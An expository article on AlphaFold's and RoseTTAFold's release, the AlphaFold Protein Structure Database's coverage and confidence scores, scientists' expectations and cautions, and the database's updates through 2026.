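RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold had similar licence terms. RoseTTAFold's code had an MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but its weights were for non-commercial use only. A drug company that wanted to run either program on its own proteins therefore faced much the same restriction.

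### Did RoseTTAFold force DeepMind's hand?

After months of waiting, AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold came out on the same day, and some observers concluded that RoseTTAFold, the academic program, had forced DeepMind to act. In the first version of *AlphaFold 2 is here*, Outeiral suggested that RoseTTAFold might have put pressure on DeepMind to release its full code, but he withdrew the suggestion after learning that DeepMind had already promised the code in its manuscript.

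The dates support the correction. Nature received DeepMind's paper on 11 May 2021. RoseTTAFold's test on CAMEO began four days later, and Baker's group posted its preprint in mid-June, so the preprint cannot have caused the submission. AlQuraishi, who had seen the manuscript as a reviewer, also writes that DeepMind planned to open the code "well before RoseTTAFold was preprinted". Outeiral does not name the source of the correction, so the two accounts may not be independent, but AlQuraishi's is first-hand.

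It is harder to rule out the weaker claim that DeepMind or Nature hurried the last steps because of the preprint. Nature accepted the paper on 12 July and published it three days later, on the same day that Science published RoseTTAFold. The two journals may have coordinated, or a paper this important might have moved quickly without any competition. Demis Hassabis referred to DeepMind's earlier pledge in his statement that day, but that does not settle whether anyone rushed.

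AlphaFold clearly influenced RoseTTAFold. "Our work is really based on their advances," Baker told Science, in a remark that GeekWire quotes. RoseTTAFold therefore shows how quickly a university laboratory could follow DeepMind once it knew roughly what worked, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon academics would have got there alone. After reading DeepMind's paper, AlQuraishi guessed that this would have taken at least five or six years.

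Outeiral and AlQuraishi disagree about what academics had lacked. Outeiral credits DeepMind's engineering and computing power, while AlQuraishi sees many conceptual advances unrelated to either. RoseTTAFold is partly consistent with both views, since Baker's group used five ideas from a conference to perform much better than every other CASP14 method in its comparison, but still did not match AlphaFold.

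## The database and what scientists expected of it

Biologists using either program still had to run their own predictions. The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database let anyone with a web browser look up a protein and download a predicted shape that was already made. Hassabis said in an interview for Kahn's *In giant leap for biology, DeepMind’s A.I. reveals secret building blocks* (2021) that DeepMind had at first considered only a website where researchers could submit sequences. Once AlphaFold could predict an average protein's shape in minutes, the company decided to run vast numbers of sequences itself and publish the results.

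### What opened on 22 July 2021

EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in England hosts the database and runs several of the public archives used to train AlphaFold. According to EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021), the first release held about 350,000 structures from humans and 20 other organisms, including the mouse, the fruit fly, the malaria parasite and the tuberculosis bacterium. The partners planned to expand it to more than 100 million structures, covering most catalogued proteins, "over the coming months".

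The first 350,000 predictions took DeepMind about 48 hours, Tunyasuvunakool told Kahn. Few others could have done this. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues reported that the human proteins alone took 930 days of processor time on V100 chips, so a laboratory with four of these chips would have needed almost eight months.

DeepMind kept the low-confidence parts of the structures, as the experts it consulted had advised. It also had a technical reason to publish whole chains. If it had cut the proteins into known domains, it would have missed folded regions that nobody had catalogued yet, and AlphaFold could not have tried to predict how the domains fit together. The website colours each residue by its pLDDT, so users can see which parts to distrust.

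### How much of the human proteome it covered

AlphaFold produced structures for 20,296 of the 20,614 human proteins (98.5%) in UniProt's reference set, which has one sequence per gene. Most of the missing proteins were longer than 2,700 residues, the limit DeepMind set to keep run times manageable. Because these proteins are so long, the predictions cover only 92.5% of human residues.

AlphaFold was confident about 58.0% of all human residues. At this level the path of the protein's backbone is generally right. The 58.0% includes the 35.7% of residues about which AlphaFold was very confident. In tests on recent experimental structures, it also got the first bend of the side chain right for about 80% of such residues. The full breakdown follows from the figures of Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues:

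| AlphaFold's prediction | Share of all human residues |
|---|---|
| Very confident (pLDDT above 90) | 35.7% |
| Confident (70 to 90) | 22.3% |
| Low confidence (below 70) | 34.5% |
| No prediction | 7.5% |

Several news reports got these numbers wrong. DW's *AI helps with huge biology advance* (2021) reported that 58% of the human predictions were reliable and that "a further 36%" might be accurate enough for uses such as drug design, which would have left only 6% in doubt. In the paper, the 36% is a subset of the 58%. DW attributed the figures to what Tunyasuvunakool had told Nature, where Callaway covered the launch. Axios' *AI accelerates solving some of biology's longtime cellular mysteries* applied the 36% to all 350,000 proteins, although it describes only the human ones. Kahn wrote of percentages of proteins, but the paper's figures are percentages of residues. The difference matters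 because AlphaFold's confidence varies along a chain, and only 43.8% of human proteins have a confident prediction for at least three-quarters of their length.

Experiments had covered 17% of the residues in human proteins, so EMBL-EBI could announce that the database more than doubled the number of high-accuracy human protein structures. But many of the very confident predictions are for proteins whose structures experimenters had already solved.

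### Why low confidence often means disorder

Many proteins contain disordered regions, which have no single fixed shape, at least when alone. Such a region has no stable set of distances for AlphaFold to predict, so it should get a low pLDDT. An earlier study had estimated that 37–50% of human residues are disordered. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues therefore expected a large share of low scores even from a perfect predictor.

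They tested the idea on a standard benchmark for programs that detect disorder. With low pLDDT as the sign of disorder, AlphaFold scored 0.897, about as well as the best specialised program. The score is the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen disordered residue as more disordered than a randomly chosen ordered one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Jumper also pointed out to Kahn that scientists' estimate of disorder, about 40%, was close to the 42% of the human proteome without a confident prediction. This is weaker evidence, because the two totals need not refer to the same residues, and AlphaFold made no prediction at all for 7.5 percentage points of the 42%. In *The structural coverage of the human proteome before and after AlphaFold*, Porta-Pardo, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues (2022) compared the residues themselves and found that 78% of those a separate program classed as disordered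 had a pLDDT below 50.

Akdel, Pires and colleagues (2022) note in *A structural biology community assessment of AlphaFold2 applications* that these tests are partly circular. Researchers often define a region as disordered because X-ray crystallography fails to show it, and AlphaFold was trained mainly on X-ray structures. A low score can also mean that the region folds only when it binds a partner, or that AlphaFold failed. DeepMind advised users to treat scores below 50 as a possible sign of disorder and to ignore the coordinates.

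### What scientists hoped for

Ewan Birney, EMBL's deputy director general, called the collection "one of the most important datasets since the mapping of the Human Genome". Edith Heard, EMBL's director general, also compared it to genomics, and argued that predictions from a program trained on public data should be public. Paul Nurse, who directs the Francis Crick Institute in London, hoped that biologists could now compare whole classes of proteins across many organisms to learn how their functions evolved, which they had previously had too few structures to do. Nurse told Kahn that scientists did "not yet really have our head around it".

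All three had ties to the project. Birney was a co-author of the human proteome paper, and Nurse chaired EMBL's science advisory committee. But the biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of the ribosome, was also impressed and said the advance had come long before many in the field expected it.

DeepMind's early partners had more specific hopes. Researchers at the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative had a molecule that killed the parasite behind leishmaniasis, but they could not image the protein they thought it attacked. Ben Perry of the initiative told Kahn that AlphaFold's structure let them "effectively start an entirely new drug discovery project". John McGeehan's group at the Centre for Enzyme Innovation was looking for enzymes that break down plastic. It sent DeepMind seven sequences, including two whose crystal structures it already had.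 McGeehan told Axios that AlphaFold's predictions for those two were identical to the crystal structures, and that the predictions had saved the project several years. A team at the University of Colorado Boulder was using predictions to study antibiotic resistance. Birney hoped that structures would help doctors work out which of a sick child's rare mutations had caused the illness.

*Great expectations* (2021), a white paper by twelve EMBL scientists (Cusack, Eustermann and colleagues), gives the fullest list of expectations. The scientists expected predicted structures to help crystallographers with old datasets they had been unable to solve, and to help interpret more than 5,700 cryo-electron microscopy maps that nobody had been able to turn into atomic models. In drug discovery, a structure might show why one compound blocks a protein and a similar one does not, or suggest a new use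 for an old drug. They thought it would take one or two decades to judge the full impact.

### The cautions voiced at the time

Cusack and colleagues also acknowledged the database's limits. It contained only single protein chains, without partner proteins, DNA, metals or drug molecules. It usually showed one shape even for proteins known to switch between several. This could be a problem for drug developers, because a receptor may have an active and an inactive form, and a predictor may return the less interesting one. Some mutations stop a protein from folding, but AlphaFold would probably still predict a folded structure, since DeepMind had not trained it to predict such effects.

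A misplaced part can also look meaningful. In *AlphaFold protein structure predictions*, Velankar, Kleywegt and Bateman give the example of a plant protein shaped like a doughnut with a short helix in the hole. A biologist might think the helix plugs the hole. But the predicted aligned error shows that its position relative to the ring can't be trusted, and its pLDDT is so low that it may not even be a helix. David, Islam and colleagues (2022) describe a similar case in *The AlphaFold Database of Protein Structures*. The human growth hormone receptor crosses the cell's membrane, but the prediction places the long tail that belongs inside the cell right beside the part that belongs outside.

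### How much was new

Before July 2021, biologists already had structural information beyond the 17% that experiments covered. Some of it came from homology modelling, in which a program predicts a protein's structure by using the known structure of a similar protein as a template. Porta-Pardo and colleagues found that experiments and homology models together covered 48% of the residues in 19,250 human proteins, and that adding AlphaFold raised the figure to 76%.

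The 76% is generous because it includes templates that share as little as 20% of their sequence with the human protein, and seven percentage points come from AlphaFold predictions with a pLDDT between 50 and 70. Without those predictions, coverage is 69%. High-quality coverage, which requires a template at least 50% identical or a pLDDT above 90, rose from 31% to 50%. The number of proteins with no structural information fell from 5,027 to 29, but 1,499 of the 5,027 would still count as uncovered if coverage required very high-confidence predictions for more than a tenth of the protein.

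David and colleagues put the improvement at less than ten percentage points by comparing AlphaFold's 58% with the roughly 50% of residues that experiments and good homology models already covered. This understates what AlphaFold added, because some of its 58% lies outside the older 50%, and biologists can use both.

AlphaFold added less for disease genes, because researchers had already studied them closely. It added high-quality structure for 19% of residues across the proteome, but only 6% to 8% in genes that drive cancer. Experiments already covered 65% of mutations likely to cause cancer, and AlphaFold added three percentage points. David and colleagues found no gain in coverage on 22 proteins involved in cancer or inherited high cholesterol. AlphaFold made high-confidence predictions for 13,059 residues, while Phyre2, their own group's homology modelling program, covered 13,214. They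 had chosen 30 proteins, but eight were too long for the website, and their predictions were available only as overlapping fragments in a separate download.

A gain that is small on average can still be useful in particular cases, such as the cancer gene *MED12*. No structural data covered the sites of three cancer mutations in this gene. The mutations are hundreds of residues apart along the protein chain, but they lie close together in AlphaFold's high-confidence model, which suggests that they may cause cancer in the same way.

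The gains were larger for bacteria, whose proteins contain less disorder and had fewer experimental structures. With AlphaFold, good structures cover 81% of residues in the tuberculosis bacterium and 85% in *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of drug-resistant infections, compared with 60% in humans. Porta-Pardo and colleagues expect this to help fight antibiotic resistance, because researchers can now screen potential drugs on a computer against nearly all of a bacterium's proteins. Their study did not look at whether anyone had found an antibiotic.

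### Experiments, mutations and drugs

The hope that predictions would speed up experiments has the clearest support. Researchers working from X-ray data on a pair of yeast proteins had identified 600 of 850 residues. Akdel and colleagues started again from the same data with AlphaFold's models and identified 818 in about a day. They also found that AlphaFold could be wrong where it was confident. In another complex, it had placed one side chain backwards with a pLDDT of 86, and only the experimental map revealed the mistake. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers were using the database's models extensively for molecular replacement.

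To predict the effects of mutations, researchers use other programs, which take a structure, swap one residue for another and estimate how much less stable the protein becomes. Akdel and colleagues tested three such programs against laboratory measurements of more than 117,000 mutations in 33 proteins. The programs did at least as well with AlphaFold's structures as with experimental ones, though they did worse where pLDDT was below 50.

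Loss of stability is only one way a mutation can cause disease. The enzyme DEGS1, which is linked to a disease of the brain's white matter, had no known structure before AlphaFold. The calculation based on AlphaFold's model predicts that one harmful mutation makes the enzyme much less stable, as experiments had already found, but that another mutation, which probably causes disease, causes almost no loss of stability. A doctor who relied on this calculation would miss the second mutation, so finding the cause of a child's illness, as Birney hoped, requires other evidence.

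Akdel and colleagues tested whether a program could find the pockets where small molecules, such as drugs, bind to proteins. In 225 proteins with known binding sites, the program did about as well on AlphaFold's structures as on experimental ones when AlphaFold was very confident about the residues around the pocket. Where AlphaFold was less confident, the predicted pockets were mostly wrong. AlphaFold's structures also don't include bound molecules. David and colleagues point out that a less accurate homology model may be more useful to a drug developer if it inherits a bound molecule from its template.

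Finding a pocket is an early step, and a candidate drug still needs years of chemistry and trials. Tsitsa and colleagues include drug research among the database's uses, as does *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025), but neither paper traces a medicine back to the database. Drugs that companies found with other kinds of AI are not evidence that the database has led to medicines. Perry's leishmaniasis project shows that a prediction can get research started, but not that it can lead to a treatment.

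### The database by 2026

DW reported that Sameer Velankar of EMBL-EBI had told Nature the database would hold about 130 million structures by the end of 2021. The expansion took longer than planned, but in 2022 the database grew to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly all catalogued proteins, according to EMBL's *AlphaFold predicts structure of almost every catalogued protein known to science*.

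The database gradually became outdated because it still used UniProt's protein sequences from April 2021, which biologists have continued to correct. In August 2025, Tsitsa and colleagues found that 631 of its 20,504 human entries no longer matched UniProt, and 136 of these proteins had links to disease. For ZNT2, a protein that carries zinc across membranes, UniProt had added about 50 residues. When the researchers ran AlphaFold on the new sequence, the regions that cross the membrane were in different places, so anyone who had used the old model to interpret a mutation might have been misled.

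EMBL-EBI and DeepMind renewed their partnership in October 2025 and updated the database to match UniProt again. They also added isoforms, the alternative versions of a protein that cells can make from the same gene. Tsitsa and colleagues warn that other resources built on the old models may still be out of date, and that AlphaMissense's ready-made predictions of mutation effects are becoming outdated too.

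The database has had millions of users, but published counts differ. In November 2025 Bertoni and colleagues counted about 4.5 million users of the website since its launch, and more than 18,000 downloads of whole proteomes. Labcompare's March 2026 announcement, *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database*, gives 3.4 million users in 190 countries. The later figure is lower, so the two sources probably counted users differently.

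That announcement concerned the biggest gap EMBL's scientists had pointed out in 2021, the lack of complexes. In *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, Han, Tsenkov and colleagues predicted structures for about 31 million pairs of proteins with AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold for complexes. About 23 million were pairs of identical proteins. They released the roughly 1.75 million of these that passed their confidence filters.

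They had tested the main filter on 1,968 proteins known to pair with an identical copy and 2,211 known to stay single. It accepted about two-thirds of the real pairs, and 86% of the pairs it accepted were real. The database could have a higher share of errors, because nearly half of the test proteins form pairs, while the proportion among the 23 million may be much lower. The website warns users to be cautious with about 343,000 of the released structures.

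Pairs of different proteins proved much harder. Only about 57,000 of 7.6 million candidates passed the same filters, and the two proteins in those pairs tended to be similar. Han and colleagues suspect that the filters, which were designed for identical pairs, don't suit these complexes well, and they plan to recalibrate the filters for a later release.
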